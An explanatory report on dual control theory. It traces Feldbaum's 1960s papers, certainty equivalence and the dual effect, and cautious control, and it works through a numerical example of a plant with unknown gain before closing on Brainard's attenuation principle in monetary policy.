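# Dual control: steering a system while learning how it works

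## The problem Feldbaum posed

Dual control is the problem of steering a system while still learning how it responds. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, posed it in a series of papers that began in 1960. It arises whenever a controller must choose actions without knowing exactly what they will do, for example, when an autopilot flies an aircraft whose handling changes with speed and height, or when a government sets an economic policy whose effects economists can only estimate. Each action both moves the system and produces evidence that can guide later actions. The action that moves the system best now may produce poor evidence, and the theory of dual control deals with how to choose when that happens.

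### The parts of a control problem

A driver steering a newly collected hire car along a straight road faces a small control problem. Control engineers call the system being controlled, here the car, the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, for now just the distance between the car and the centre of its lane. The input is whatever the driver does to change the state, here turning the steering wheel. Noise is anything else that pushes the car about in ways the driver neither chooses nor foresees, such as gusts of wind and ruts in the road. The cost is a number that grows as things go badly. It is commonly the square of the distance from the lane centre, added up over the journey, so that one large departure counts for more than several small ones. Feedback is the use of measurements to choose inputs, as when the driver sees that the car has drifted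 and turns the wheel to bring it back.

The gain, which is how far the plant moves per unit of input, also matters. A driver knows a familiar car's gain from habit, but the hire car's steering may be heavier or sharper than expected. A driver who barely touches the wheel on a straight road will hold the lane well but reach the first sharp bend knowing almost nothing about how the car turns. Weaving a little on an empty stretch makes the driving untidy for a few seconds but prepares the driver better for the bend.

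Sometimes a controller cannot do its job without such a test. Rantzer's Lund University slides, *Dual Control Revisited*, give the example of an antenna that has to point at a target. The controller can measure only signal strength, which it can use to work out how far off the antenna points, but not whether the error is to the left or to the right. To find out, it has to move the antenna, and half the time the move will make reception worse.

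### Feldbaum's papers and the adaptive control of the 1950s

Engineers were already building controllers that adjusted themselves. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, who borrowed the word "adaptation" from biology and defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The motive came from aerospace, where a high-performance aircraft meets such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with fixed settings works well in only a small part of that range.

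The best-known scheme of the time, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958, became known as the MIT rule. It has two loops. In the inner loop an ordinary feedback controller flies the aircraft, using some adjustable setting θ. In the outer loop a mechanism watches the error e, the difference between what the aircraft does and what a reference says it should do, and changes θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −k · e · (∂e/∂θ),

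where k is a positive constant. If the error is positive and raising θ would raise it further, the rule lowers θ, and it does so faster when the error is large. Engineers soon found that the rule could make the whole system unstable, especially when there was a long enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. Rantzer sums up early adaptive flight control as several schemes and no analysis, and lists the crash of the X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967 among its disasters.

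In the MIT rule, the outer loop learns from whatever errors the flight produces, but the rule never makes the aircraft perform a manoeuvre in order to learn from it. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba came nearer to Feldbaum's problem in 1959, working from the mathematics of multistage decisions. They described control processes as evolving through three stages: deterministic, stochastic and adaptive. In the adaptive stage, the designer knows very little about the plant's dynamics or even about the statistics of the random disturbances. Feldbaum's contribution was to treat reducing the controller's initial ignorance as part of the input's purpose.

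According to *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, a biography from the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Feldbaum was born in 1913, trained as a power engineer and then as a mathematician, and won a State Prize in 1953 for work on analogue computers. In the early 1950s he put the general problem of optimal control to Lev Pontryagin's group of mathematicians, whose work on it led to the maximum principle, a central result of the subject. He also founded a laboratory for "search and self-adjusting systems", which built automatic optimizers, devices that search for the input that minimizes a plant's output. Such a device has to try inputs to find the minimum, so Feldbaum probably met the need to investigate a plant while controlling it as a practical problem before he treated it as a theoretical one.

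The theory appeared in four parts in the journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* (Automation and Remote Control) between September 1960 and February 1961. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, compared the basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control and stated the design problem of finding the closed-loop system that is best in the statistical sense. A radio receiver has to recover a message from a noisy signal, and a controller has to learn about the plant from noisy measurements. Unlike the receiver, which cannot influence what the transmitter sends, the controller affects its own measurements through its inputs.

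Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. II* (1960) gives the basic formulae and a general procedure for finding the optimal controller, first for an open-loop system and then for a closed-loop one, and compares the two solutions. The third part, *Theory of dual control* (1961), which the journal printed without a number, works through two cases. In the first, the controller must hold a linear plant steady while minimizing mean-square error. In the second, the plant's output traces a parabola as the input varies, and the controller must search for the lowest point. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extends the procedure to plants with memory and with several inputs and outputs. The journal received the first two parts on 23 March 1960 and the last on 6 June, so the scheme was largely complete before any of it appeared in print.

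Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described dual control as a combination of trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with "directive ones" that bring the plant to the required state. A single action can serve both purposes. For example, one turn of the steering wheel can correct a car's position and reveal how the car steers, so the controller has to consider both effects when choosing the turn.

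Later writers often describe the pair differently. Annaswamy and Fradkov say Feldbaum called for a probing component, to improve identification of the plant, and a caution component, to keep the control action stable. Probing means changing an action to get better information for later decisions, and caution means changing an action, usually by making it smaller, because its effect is uncertain. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, cite Feldbaum's 1965 book among their sources for the need for caution, which gives the attribution some support. But directing and investigating are two effects that any input may have, while caution and probing are two ways in which uncertainty changes the choice of input. Caution and probing can also call for opposite changes to the same input.

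*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives "exploration–exploitation tradeoff" as the current term for the division of effort between estimation and control that Feldbaum's papers emphasised. The simplest model of this tradeoff is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Rantzer lists several reasons why control is harder. A control action can change what the controller will be able to learn later, measurements are often incomplete, and the real plant has behaviour that the model omits. A control action also changes the state from which the next one is taken, so a driver who swerves badly must continue from a different place on the road, whereas a gambler who tries a bad machine loses one stake and faces the same machines again.

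### Open-loop, feedback and closed-loop control

What separates one class of controller from another in this theory is the information that goes into each choice of input.

An open-loop controller fixes its whole sequence of inputs before the run begins and uses no measurements. A washing machine works this way when it runs a timed programme without checking whether the clothes are clean.

A feedback controller uses the measurements it has made so far. The great majority of working controllers are of this kind, and some are elaborate. One design that Bar-Shalom and Tse include in their comparisons, the open-loop-optimal feedback controller, updates its beliefs after each measurement and computes the best sequence of inputs for all the remaining steps, on the assumption that no more measurements will arrive. It applies the first input in the sequence. When the next measurement arrives, it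 discards the rest of the plan and computes a new one on the same assumption.

A closed-loop controller uses past measurements together with the knowledge that more will come. (Engineers commonly call any system with feedback "closed loop", but from here on this report uses the narrower sense of Bar-Shalom and Tse.) Like a feedback controller, it cannot see future measurements, but it has a probability model of them. Before weaving on the empty road, the driver does not know whether the steering is heavy or light, but does know that weaving will reduce the uncertainty, and can judge roughly by how much. Statisticians call this kind of reasoning preposterior analysis, which means working out, before an experiment, what the state of knowledge is likely to be after it and what that improvement is worth.

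At the last step of a run, learning has no expected value because no later decision can use it. Feedback and closed-loop controllers therefore face the same problem at that step, and dual control offers no advantage in a run of one step.

Passive learning means updating beliefs from whatever data arrive, without choosing actions for the data they will bring, while active learning means taking into account how actions will affect future knowledge when choosing them. A feedback controller that re-estimates the gain after every step learns passively, though it may learn a great deal because the inputs it applies for other reasons are also informative. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this "accidental" learning. A closed-loop controller learns actively. The two controllers may process a given measurement identically and differ only in how they chose the input that produced it.

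### A plant with one unknown number

The smallest example that shows all of this has a single state and a single unknown:

x(next) = x + b·u + e.

Here x is the plant's position, u is the input, b is the gain and e is noise, drawn afresh at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The controller measures x exactly and is given σ² but not b. It represents b by a normal distribution with mean b̂, the current estimate, and variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The aim is to keep x near zero, so the penalty at each step is x², added up over the run, with no penalty on the input. In the hire car example, x is the distance from the lane centre, u is the turn of the wheel and b is the steering response that the driver has yet to learn.

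Engineers call this plant an integrator because its position is the running total of everything that has pushed it. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, numerically computed the optimal dual control law for such an integrator with a constant but unknown gain. Bar-Shalom and Tse used a similar problem that multiplies x by a known factor, adds a known constant push at each step, and penalizes the size of the input.

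If b were known, the optimal rule would be to choose u = −x/b at every step, which would bring the state to zero apart from the noise. With b unknown, the input multiplies an uncertain quantity. One standard device is to treat b as a second part of the state, one that never changes and that the controller never observes directly. The plant then contains a product of a state and an input, so it is no longer linear. Bar-Shalom and Tse note that controlling any linear system with unknown parameters is a nonlinear problem, and that the optimal solution is unknown for all but a few such problems. According to *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), finding the optimal dual controller remains intractable in general.

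What the controller needs to carry from one step to the next is, however, very little. The position x and the two numbers b̂ and P contain everything in the past that bears on the future. Together they form the belief state, the plant's state joined to the controller's probability distribution over what it does not know. (Some authors call it the hyperstate.)

The rule for updating the belief takes a few lines. After applying u, the controller sees how far the plant moved:

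x(next) − x = b·u + e.

Dividing by u gives b + e/u. This is a direct measurement of the gain with an error of variance σ²/u². Doubling the input cuts that variance to a quarter, because the noise stays the same size while the movement that the gain produces doubles. When two independent normal sources of information about the same number meet, their precisions add, precision being one divided by the variance. The prior belief has precision 1/P and the new measurement has precision u²/σ², so

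1/P(next) = 1/P + u²/σ²,

or, rearranged,

P(next) = Pσ² / (σ² + Pu²).

The estimate moves too. The controller had expected the plant to move by b̂·u, and it corrects b̂ in proportion to the surprise:

b̂(next) = b̂ + [Pu / (σ² + Pu²)] · (x(next) − x − b̂u).

The correction is large when the controller was very uncertain and small when the noise is strong. When u is zero, the factor in square brackets is also zero, so the estimate doesn't change and P(next) equals P. The plant still moves, but only because of the noise, so its movement gives no information about the gain.

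The examples use x = 1, b̂ = 0.5, P = 1 and σ² = 1 throughout. The plant is one unit from its target. The best estimate is that one unit of input moves it half a unit, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 1. The probability that b is negative is about 0.31, and if it is, an input meant as a correction will push the plant further from its target. This problem can arise in economic policy when the direction of an instrument's effect is in dispute.

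| Input u | Expected next position, x + b̂u | Variance after the step, P(next) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −4 | −1 | 0.06 |

Suppose the controller chooses u = −1 and the plant moves by −0.8, to 0.2. The expected movement was −0.5, so the surprise is −0.3. The factor in square brackets is −0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.15 to 0.65. The variance falls to 0.5. If the plant had landed at 3 instead, the estimate would have fallen to −0.75, but the variance would still have fallen to 0.5.

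Active learning is possible in this example because P(next) depends on P, σ² and u, but not on the measured position. The controller can therefore compute, before it acts, exactly how much uncertainty each candidate input will leave, though it cannot know which way the estimate will move. A feedback controller with the same formula uses it only after acting, to update its beliefs.

Because u enters the formula as a square, a push in the wrong direction gives as much information about b as an equal push in the right one. The squares add up over several steps, whatever their order, so one input of size 2 gives as much information as sixteen inputs of size 0.5. Good control needs small signals and good estimation needs large ones, a conflict that *Dual adaptive controllers* (2025), a lecture from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, calls the "fundamental paradox of adaptive control".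 In the table, the input of −4 gives the controller by far the best knowledge of the gain but, on the controller's own estimate, leaves the plant as far from the target as it started, on the other side.

Bar-Shalom and Tse say that control has a dual effect when inputs influence the controller's later uncertainty as well as the plant's movement. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) restates their formal definition, under which control has no dual effect of second order if the variance of the estimation error, given all the data so far, does not depend on past inputs. Many uncertain plants meet that condition. Suppose the gain were known to be 1 and the unknown were instead a steady sideways drift d, so that x(next) = x + u + d + e. The controller could subtract its own input from the movement and be left with d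 + e. If the variance of d started at 1, it would end the step at 0.5 whatever the size of the push, so deliberate experiments would not help. The unknown gain is different because the input multiplies it.

The example also assumes that b never changes, so P can fall or stay level but never rise. Feldbaum's *On optimal control of Markov processes* (1962) deals with plants whose characteristics change at random. He found that the optimal controller for such a plant stores new information while obsolete information decays. If the gain b took a random step of variance q each time, the formula for P(next) would have an added q, and the estimate of b would grow steadily less certain if the controller applied no input.

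Passive learning can stall even when the gain is constant. At x = 1 a feedback controller has a reason to push, and any push also gives it information about the gain. At x = 0 the plant is already on target and any push is likely to move it off, so a controller that considers only the next position applies nothing, and P stays at 1. Noise then moves the plant away from zero, typically by about one unit in a step, and the controller has to correct the error with the same poor estimate of the gain. A closed-loop controller at x = 0 can weigh the error a small push is likely to cause now against the benefit of knowing the gain better when it has to make that correction.

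## Acting as if the best estimate were true

The simplest way to choose an input when the gain is uncertain is to put the estimate b̂ where the gain should go and ignore the variance P. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence: the controller acts as if its current best estimate were exactly true. In the running example the known-gain rule u = −x/b therefore becomes

u = −x/b̂.

With x = 1 and b̂ = 0.5, the rule gives u = −2, which brings the expected next position to zero. After the next measurement, the controller updates b̂ and applies the same formula again. It learns passively, since the formula does not depend on P.

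The attraction is that the work splits in two. One engineer can design the best estimator without asking what the estimates are for, and another can design the best control law for a plant with known parameters. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that many adaptive controllers work this way in practice. They give the rule for a slightly more general plant, x(next) = a·x + b·u + e, with a penalty U·u² on the input:

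u = −a·b̂·x / (U + b̂²).

Setting a = 1 and U = 0 returns the rule above.

The term "certainty equivalence" comes from economics. The earliest uses that Derpich and Yüksel know of, cited in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (2022), are in papers by Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) on planning under uncertainty. Later authors have defined it differently. In the theorems below, it means that the controller inserts its estimate into the rule for a known plant. Van de Water and Willems (1981) instead defined a certainty-equivalent input as the average, over everything the controller considers possible, of the input that would be ideal if there were no uncertainty. The two definitions agree when the ideal input is a fixed multiple of the unknown quantity and the estimate is that quantity's average. They differ in the running example, where the ideal input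 is −x/b, because the average of 1/b over a normal distribution does not exist: values of b close to zero contribute without limit.

### Where the rule is optimal

Suppose the controller knows the gain b exactly but sees the position x only through a noisy sensor. Its belief now concerns x, with mean x̂ and variance V. If it applies u, the expected square of the next position is

(x̂ + b·u)² + V + σ².

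The input u = −x̂/b makes the first term zero, and no input affects the other two. The best rule for the next step is therefore the known-plant rule with the estimated position in place of the true one.

To be best over a whole run, the rule must also lose nothing by ignoring how inputs affect later uncertainty. Here they have no effect on it. If the sensor's error has variance s², the variance after the next measurement satisfies

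1/V(next) = 1/(V + σ²) + 1/s²,

and u does not appear. With σ² = s² = 1, V settles at about 0.62 whether the controller pushes hard, gently or not at all.

The same argument works for any linear plant with known parameters, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, a combination that control theorists call the linear-quadratic-Gaussian or LQG problem. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, derive the rule by working backwards from the last step. For a plant with one state and one input, they write the cost of the rest of the run, for a given state and input, as

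p·x² + n·(u − k·x)² + a constant that comes from the noise,

where p, n and k depend only on the plant, the penalties and the number of steps left. A controller that sees x chooses u = k·x and makes the middle term vanish. A controller that has only x̂ and V faces a middle term whose expected value is n·(u − k·x̂)² + n·k²·V. Choosing u = k·x̂ removes the first part. The second part is the price of not seeing the state, and the controller pays it whatever it does, since V follows a schedule that the inputs cannot change.

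According to Derpich and Yüksel, when the plant and the sensor are linear and time moves in steps, the controller does best to act on the estimate x̂ alone, even if the noise is not Gaussian. Without Gaussian noise, x̂ is no longer a linear function of the measurements, so it is harder to compute.

The certainty-equivalent input is also optimal for the plant with an unknown sideways drift d from the previous section, because the input doesn't affect how fast the controller learns d. With d̂ as the estimate of the drift, that input is u = −(x + d̂) at every step. An unknown parameter alone doesn't make the rule suboptimal, but the rule can be suboptimal when the input affects how much the controller will know.

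### The dual effect and the theorem of 1974

Bar-Shalom and Tse made this precise in 1974. The previous section gave their condition for no dual effect of second order, that the variance of the estimation error does not depend on past inputs. The error is the true state minus its mean given all measurements and inputs so far. For order r, the error's r-th central moments, given the data, must be the same under any sequence of inputs as they would be if every input were zero. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) states the condition by comparing any two sets of control policies, and recovers Bar-Shalom and Tse's version when one of the sets always applies zero input.

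Their theorem covers linear plants with quadratic cost, and the sensor may be nonlinear. As Derpich and Yüksel restate it, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of the cost penalties if and only if control has no dual effect of second order. For almost fifty years, engineers could use the theorem to check whichever property was easier and infer the other.

Derpich and Yüksel found that one of the two directions is false. Certainty equivalence is optimal if inputs cannot affect uncertainty, but it can also be optimal when they can. The proof of the converse contained a faulty step.

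Suppose certainty equivalence is optimal for every penalty R on the input. Then the expected cost of future uncertainty either does not depend on the current input or is lowest exactly at the certainty-equivalent input. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second possibility, arguing that changing R moves the certainty-equivalent input but not the lowest point of the cost of future uncertainty, which does not involve the current R. They overlooked the case in which the estimate is zero. The certainty-equivalent input is then zero for every R, so the cost of future uncertainty can be lowest there whatever the value of R.

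Their counterexample uses this gap. The plant is x(next) = F·x + G·u + v, the starting position has mean 0 and variance 1, and there are two inputs. At the first step the sensor returns 0 regardless of the position, so the controller's estimate stays at 0 and the certainty-equivalent input is 0. At the second step the sensor reports only whether the position is positive or negative. If the first input has pushed the plant far to the right, "positive" is almost certain and the report carries little information. The report is most informative when both answers are equally likely, which requires a first input of 0. With F = G = 1 and noise of variance 1, the expected variance after the second measurement is about 0.73 if the first input is 0 and about 1.41 if it is 2. Inputs therefore affect uncertainty, but certainty equivalence is still optimal because the best input for control is also the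 most informative one.

A dual effect is therefore a reason to doubt certainty equivalence, but no longer proof that it fails. Bar-Shalom and Tse required that no input sequence could alter the uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel show that a weaker condition is enough to guarantee certainty equivalence: the size of the estimation error must be the same for all policies in some set that contains both the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, disturbances are bounded, and a sensor is exact while the plant stays within a distance M of its target and noisy beyond that. The ordinary control law never lets the plant leave the exact range. A large enough input would push it out and make the measurements noisy, so the plant has a dual effect under the old definition, but no sensible controller would apply such an input. The weaker condition is harder to check in general,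 since it refers to an optimal policy that the engineer usually does not have.

Engineers can sometimes remove a dual effect by changing the system's design. In *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues studied plants that share a communication network, where a scheduler uses the plant's state to decide whether to transmit. The controller's inputs therefore affect what information it later receives. If the scheduling rule ignores past inputs, certainty equivalence holds again, but the scheduler is not optimal.

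### Sensors that depend on the input

A plant can be linear, with fully known parameters, and still have a dual effect through its sensor. Corva gives a very small example. The position starts with mean 0 and variance 1, the plant adds the input and noise of variance 1, and the sensor reads the position with some error. If the error variance is fixed, the inputs u = 0 and u = 2 leave the same uncertainty about the position. Corva then lets the error variance grow with distance, R(x) = 1 + x², as it would for a sensor that works best at close range. Before the measurement, the position has variance 2 under either input. The sensor's error variance is 1 if the position stays at 0 and 5 if it moves to 2. The estimator therefore gives the new measurement a weight of 2/3 for u = 0 and 2/7 for u = 2, and the variance left after the measurement is about 0.67 and 1.43, respectively.

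Corva's calculation uses a standard approximate filter that evaluates the noise at the predicted position, so the figures are not exact, but the direction of the effect is clear. Whether the effect hurts a certainty-equivalent controller depends on the target. With the target at 0, staying put keeps the plant closest to the target and also gives the clearest reading, much as in Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample. With the target at 2, the controller has to choose between being near the target and getting a clear reading from the same sensor.

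The effect is stronger when the input multiplies the state inside the measurement. The sensor then returns y = C·u·x + z, where C is a constant and z is noise, so with zero input it returns only noise. For such a sensor, *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) showed that two steps before the end of a run, the best input is no longer a fixed multiple of the estimate plus a constant, because it minimizes the usual quadratic plus a term that shrinks as the input makes the sensor more sensitive.

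Maynard-Zhang and colleagues asked how much this matters over a long run. The certainty-equivalent input is proportional to the estimate, so a small estimate produces a small input and a faint measurement, which hardly changes the estimate. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, the controller applies no input and measures only noise, so the estimate stays at zero for the whole run and the controller does no better than an open-loop controller with no sensor.

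They sum up the strength of the feedback from information to action in one number, q, which rises with the sensitivity of the sensor and falls with its noise. When the estimate is small, each step multiplies its expected square by about D² + q, where D is the factor by which the position shrinks under ideal control. If D² + q is below 1, the estimate shrinks toward zero and the controller gradually loses the use of its sensor. Their formulae give four thresholds for q, which are about 0.05, 0.12, 0.87 and 3.43 for a plant that keeps 0.9 of its position at each step, with an input effect of 1 and equal penalties on position and input.

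| Information strength q | Saving of the optimal controller over open-loop control | Saving of certainty equivalence over open-loop control |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Bounded, however long the run | Bounded |
| 0.12 to 0.87 | Grows in proportion to the run | Bounded |
| Above 3.43 | Grows in proportion to the run | Grows in proportion to the run |

In the middle row, the certainty-equivalent controller falls behind the optimum by an amount that grows steadily with the length of the run. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues proved this without finding the optimal controller, which nobody knows how to compute. They built a controller that follows the certainty-equivalent rule but occasionally adds an extra push when the estimate is small and the uncertainty high, and showed that it already reduces the total loss by an amount proportional to the length of the run. In the LQG problem, feedback always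 achieves such a reduction, and certainty equivalence achieves all of it. The theorems do not settle how certainty equivalence fares between 0.87 and 3.43, though in the simulations its advantage appears only near the top of that range. The results cover plants with one state and one input.

### When future costs do not reward learning

In the running example the input always affects what the controller will know about the gain, so the surviving half of the 1974 theorem does not guarantee that certainty equivalence is optimal there. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, asked whether it could still be the right choice at a given step. They kept the unknown gain but dropped the position, so the input u produces a measurement equal to the gain times u plus noise. The belief about the gain follows the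 same formulae as in the running example. They write m for the estimate, which is b̂ in the running example, and J(m, P) for the expected cost of the remaining steps as a function of the belief.

A measurement does two things to the belief. It lowers the variance by some amount, η, and it moves the estimate by a random amount whose variance is also exactly η. In the running example, u = −2 lowers P from 1 to 0.2, so η = 0.8, and the estimate will typically move by about 0.9 in one direction or the other. For a small η the average change in the future cost is approximately

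η · ( ½ ∂²J/∂m² − ∂J/∂P ).

The first term is the effect of the estimate moving about, and the second is the effect of the lower variance. If the two cancel at every belief, so that

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²,

the expected future cost does not depend on the input. Wang and colleagues prove that, for reasonably smooth J, this holds for large changes as well as small ones, and that no other J has the property. The equation is the one that describes heat spreading along a bar, with P in the place of time.

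The function J = m² + P satisfies this condition, since ∂J/∂P and half the second derivative of m² both equal 1. Checking with the running values, m = 0.5 and P = 1, confirms this. The last column shows what happens if uncertainty is given twice the weight.

| Input u | P(next) | Expected m² after the step | Expected m² + P | Expected m² + 2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
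| −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| −4 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.31 |

The column is constant because m² + P is the expected value of the square of the true gain, and a future measurement cannot change, on average, the expected value of a fixed quantity. The same is true of every other solution, because Wang and colleagues show that the functions satisfying the equation are exactly the averages, under the current belief, of costs that depend only on the true gain. If the future cost has this form, learning does not change it on average, so the certainty-equivalent input is optimal at that step, provided that it also minimizes the immediate cost.

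Any sufficiently smooth J can be split into a neutral part of this kind and a remainder that provides all the incentive to learn. The incentive can also vanish over only part of the range. For example, if the future cost is the amount by which P exceeds some tolerance, and zero otherwise, a controller whose P is already within the tolerance gains nothing from further precision and can follow the certainty-equivalent rule.

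The result covers a single step with a J chosen in advance, but in a real run J is determined by the later decisions. With the simplest cost Wang and colleagues use, (u − b)² at each step, where u is the input and b the unknown gain, that J does not satisfy the heat equation. At the last step the best input is u = m, with an expected cost of P. For the step before, J is therefore P, so ∂J/∂P is 1 while the second derivative in m is 0. With m = 0.5, P = 1 and noise of variance 1, the best first input of a two-step run is about 0.8, while the certainty-equivalent input is 0.5. Wang and colleagues state that they do not prove optimality over a whole run.

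Their proviso about the immediate cost matters even more for the running example. The immediate cost there depends on the plant's next position, and therefore on the product of the input and the unknown gain. The certainty-equivalent input does not minimize this cost, so the rule can choose the wrong input even on the last step of a run, when learning has no value.

### When the rule does worse than doing nothing

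The expected square of the next position, for a controller uncertain about the gain, is

(x + b̂·u)² + P·u² + σ².

The first term is what the controller would expect if its estimate were right, and the last is noise. The middle term appears because the input multiplies any error in b̂. A certainty-equivalent controller sets the first term to zero and ignores the middle one.

With the running numbers, the input u = −2 gives 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, while doing nothing gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Ignoring noise, u = −2 brings the plant to its target if the true gain is 0.5. The plant lands at −2 if the gain is 1.5, one standard deviation above the estimate, and at 2 if the gain is −0.5, one standard deviation below. The input leaves the plant farther from the target than it began whenever the true gain is negative or greater than 1, which has probability about 0.62.

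For general values, substituting u = −x/b̂ gives an expected cost of x²·P/b̂² + σ², against x² + σ² for doing nothing. The rule is therefore worse than inaction whenever

P > b̂².

The rule is worse than doing nothing whenever the standard deviation of the estimate is larger than the estimate. When the two are equal, the controller's estimate implies about a 16 per cent chance that the gain has the opposite sign. The formula also explains why certainty equivalence works well enough in so many controllers. If the standard deviation is ten per cent of the estimate, P/b̂² is 0.01, and the rule adds one per cent of x² to a cost that probably comes mostly from noise.

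The rule can do far worse over two steps than over one. The push of −2 lowers the variance to 0.2, but it also moves the estimate, perhaps close to zero. If the plant lands at 1.2, the updated estimate is 0.02, and the rule calls for an input of −60, with an expected cost of about 720 at the next step. The closer the plant lands to 1.25, the closer the estimate is to zero and the larger the input. Because the plant can land arbitrarily close to 1.25, the expected cost of following the rule for two steps is infinite, while the expected cost of doing nothing for two steps is 5. Most runs will not produce such extreme inputs, and a simulation of a few thousand runs would show a large but finite average.

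Limiting or penalizing the size of the input keeps it finite. In Klenske and Hennig's formula, with a = 1, the input goes to zero as b̂ does, and its size never exceeds |x|/(2√U). The formula still doesn't account for P, and by the same comparison it does worse than inaction at the next step whenever P > b̂² + U. Klenske and Hennig observe that certainty-equivalent controllers often overshoot badly at the start of a run or after the plant's parameters have changed, when P is large compared with b̂².

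*On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* proves that, for one class of problem, the estimates can settle on a wrong value, so time does not always correct them. The loss at a single step is easier to reduce. It comes entirely from the term P·u², which a controller can shrink by making u smaller.

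## Caution, and how it can stop learning

### The rule that minimizes the next cost

A controller can do better at the next step by choosing the input that minimizes the whole expected cost, including the part that comes from P. The term P·u² in that cost comes from averaging b²·u² over the controller's belief. The average of b² is b̂² + P, because a variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. Multiplied out, the expected cost is

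x² + 2b̂·x·u + (b̂² + P)·u² + σ².

As a function of u this is a parabola, whose lowest point is where the slope, 2b̂·x + 2(b̂² + P)·u, equals zero:

u = −b̂·x / (b̂² + P).

Engineers call a controller that follows this rule cautious. The variance matters because the cost squares errors, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The certainty-equivalent push took the plant to −2 or 2 when the gain was one standard deviation off. These two positions average to the target, but their squares average to 4, which is P·u². *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026) splits the cost into the square of the expected error and the variance of the error. The certainty-equivalent rule minimizes the first part, and the cautious rule minimizes the sum.

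With the running numbers, x = 1, b̂ = 0.5, P = 1 and σ² = 1, the cautious input is −0.5/1.25 = −0.4.

| Controller | Input u | Expected next cost | P(next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −2 | 5 | 0.20 |

The cautious input is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by b̂²/(b̂² + P). If the standard deviation of the estimate is ten per cent of the estimate, the factor is 0.99 and caution makes almost no difference. If the two are equal, the factor is one half. In the running example the standard deviation is twice the estimate, so the factor is one fifth. Ritschel points out that the two rules converge as P goes to zero, though the estimate they use may still be wrong.

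The rule also prevents the very large inputs that certainty equivalence produces when the estimate is close to zero. For a given P, the cautious input is at most |x|/(2√P) in size. In the example where certainty equivalence gave an input of −60, the cautious rule gives −0.12, with an expected cost of about 2.4.

Learning has no value on the last step of a run, so every optimal controller uses the cautious rule there, as Klenske and Hennig note. Åström (1987) derives the rule for the same integrator in *Adaptive Control* and also calls it myopic control, because it looks only one step ahead.

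Before the last step, the information in the measurement is also useful, and the cautious controller does poorly at gathering it. One certainty-equivalent push of 2 gives as much information about the gain as 25 cautious pushes of 0.4. From the same belief, the cautious push is never larger than the certainty-equivalent one, so the cautious controller never learns more from a step.

### Doing less in economic policy

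Economists know this rule from William Brainard's work on a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the economy will respond to a policy. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) found that the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. In the notation of the running example, x is the gap between national income and its target, u is the change in policy and b is the effect of one unit of policy on income. To minimize the expected squared gap, the policymaker should choose u = −b̂x/(b̂² + P), a smaller change than a policymaker sure of the effect should make. *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (Reinhart, 2003) calls this the principle of attenuation.

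Simon and Theil had proved certainty equivalence in economic planning for a different kind of uncertainty. Their principle lets a policymaker ignore uncertainty about disturbances to the economy, as *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, explains. In the running example, the disturbances are the noise e, whose variance σ² adds to the expected cost but does not appear in the rule for u.

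The paper also distinguishes caution, a smaller total response, from gradualism, a response spread over time. Repeated cautious steps can produce both. After an input of −0.4, the plant is at 0.8 on average, so the controller will probably push again in the same direction. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's static model to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal there.

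Central bankers have used this argument. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, advised policymakers to work out the right response ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". He thought the principle extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, comparing policy to a medicine of unknown strength, which one should begin with a somewhat smaller dose. A doctor who starts with a low dose also plans to watch the patient and adjust it, but a static model covers only one decision and so leaves out the adjustment.

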